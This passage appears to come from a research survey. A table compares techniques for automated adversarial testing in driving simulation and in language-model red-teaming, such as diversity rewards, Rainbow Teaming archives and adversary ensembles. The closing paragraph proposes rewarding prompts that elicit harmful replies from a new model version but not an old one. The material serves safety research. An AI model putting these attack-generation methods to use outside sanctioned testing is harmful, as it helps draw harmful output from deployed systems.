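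| Remedy | Driving | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for improbable behaviour | yes | yes |
| Reward for differing from earlier attempts | yes | yes |
| Sampling many failures instead of seeking the best one | yes | yes |
| Archive with a place for each kind of failure | yes | yes, in Rainbow Teaming |
| Importance weights for rare failures | yes | yes, for single tokens |
| Ensemble of separately trained adversaries | yes | no |
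| Replay with a careful substitute driver | yes | no |
| Comparing tactics with the goal removed | no | yes |
| Many alternating rounds of training for both sides | no | yes |

The entries cover only the studies described here. A substitute driver has no obvious use in testing language models, because a model can always refuse. An ensemble would be easy to try, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests a version that takes less compute, in which one adversary trains with several sets of instructions.

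The method that Lee and colleagues used to compare two collision avoidance systems could also be used to compare two versions of a language model. A developer could reward prompts that draw a harmful reply from the new version but not from the old one. The same classifier would score both replies, so a classifier error that affects both scores equally would add no reward. Replaying a stored prompt is also simpler than replaying a crash, because the new model receives exactly the same words and timing differences can't affect the comparison.
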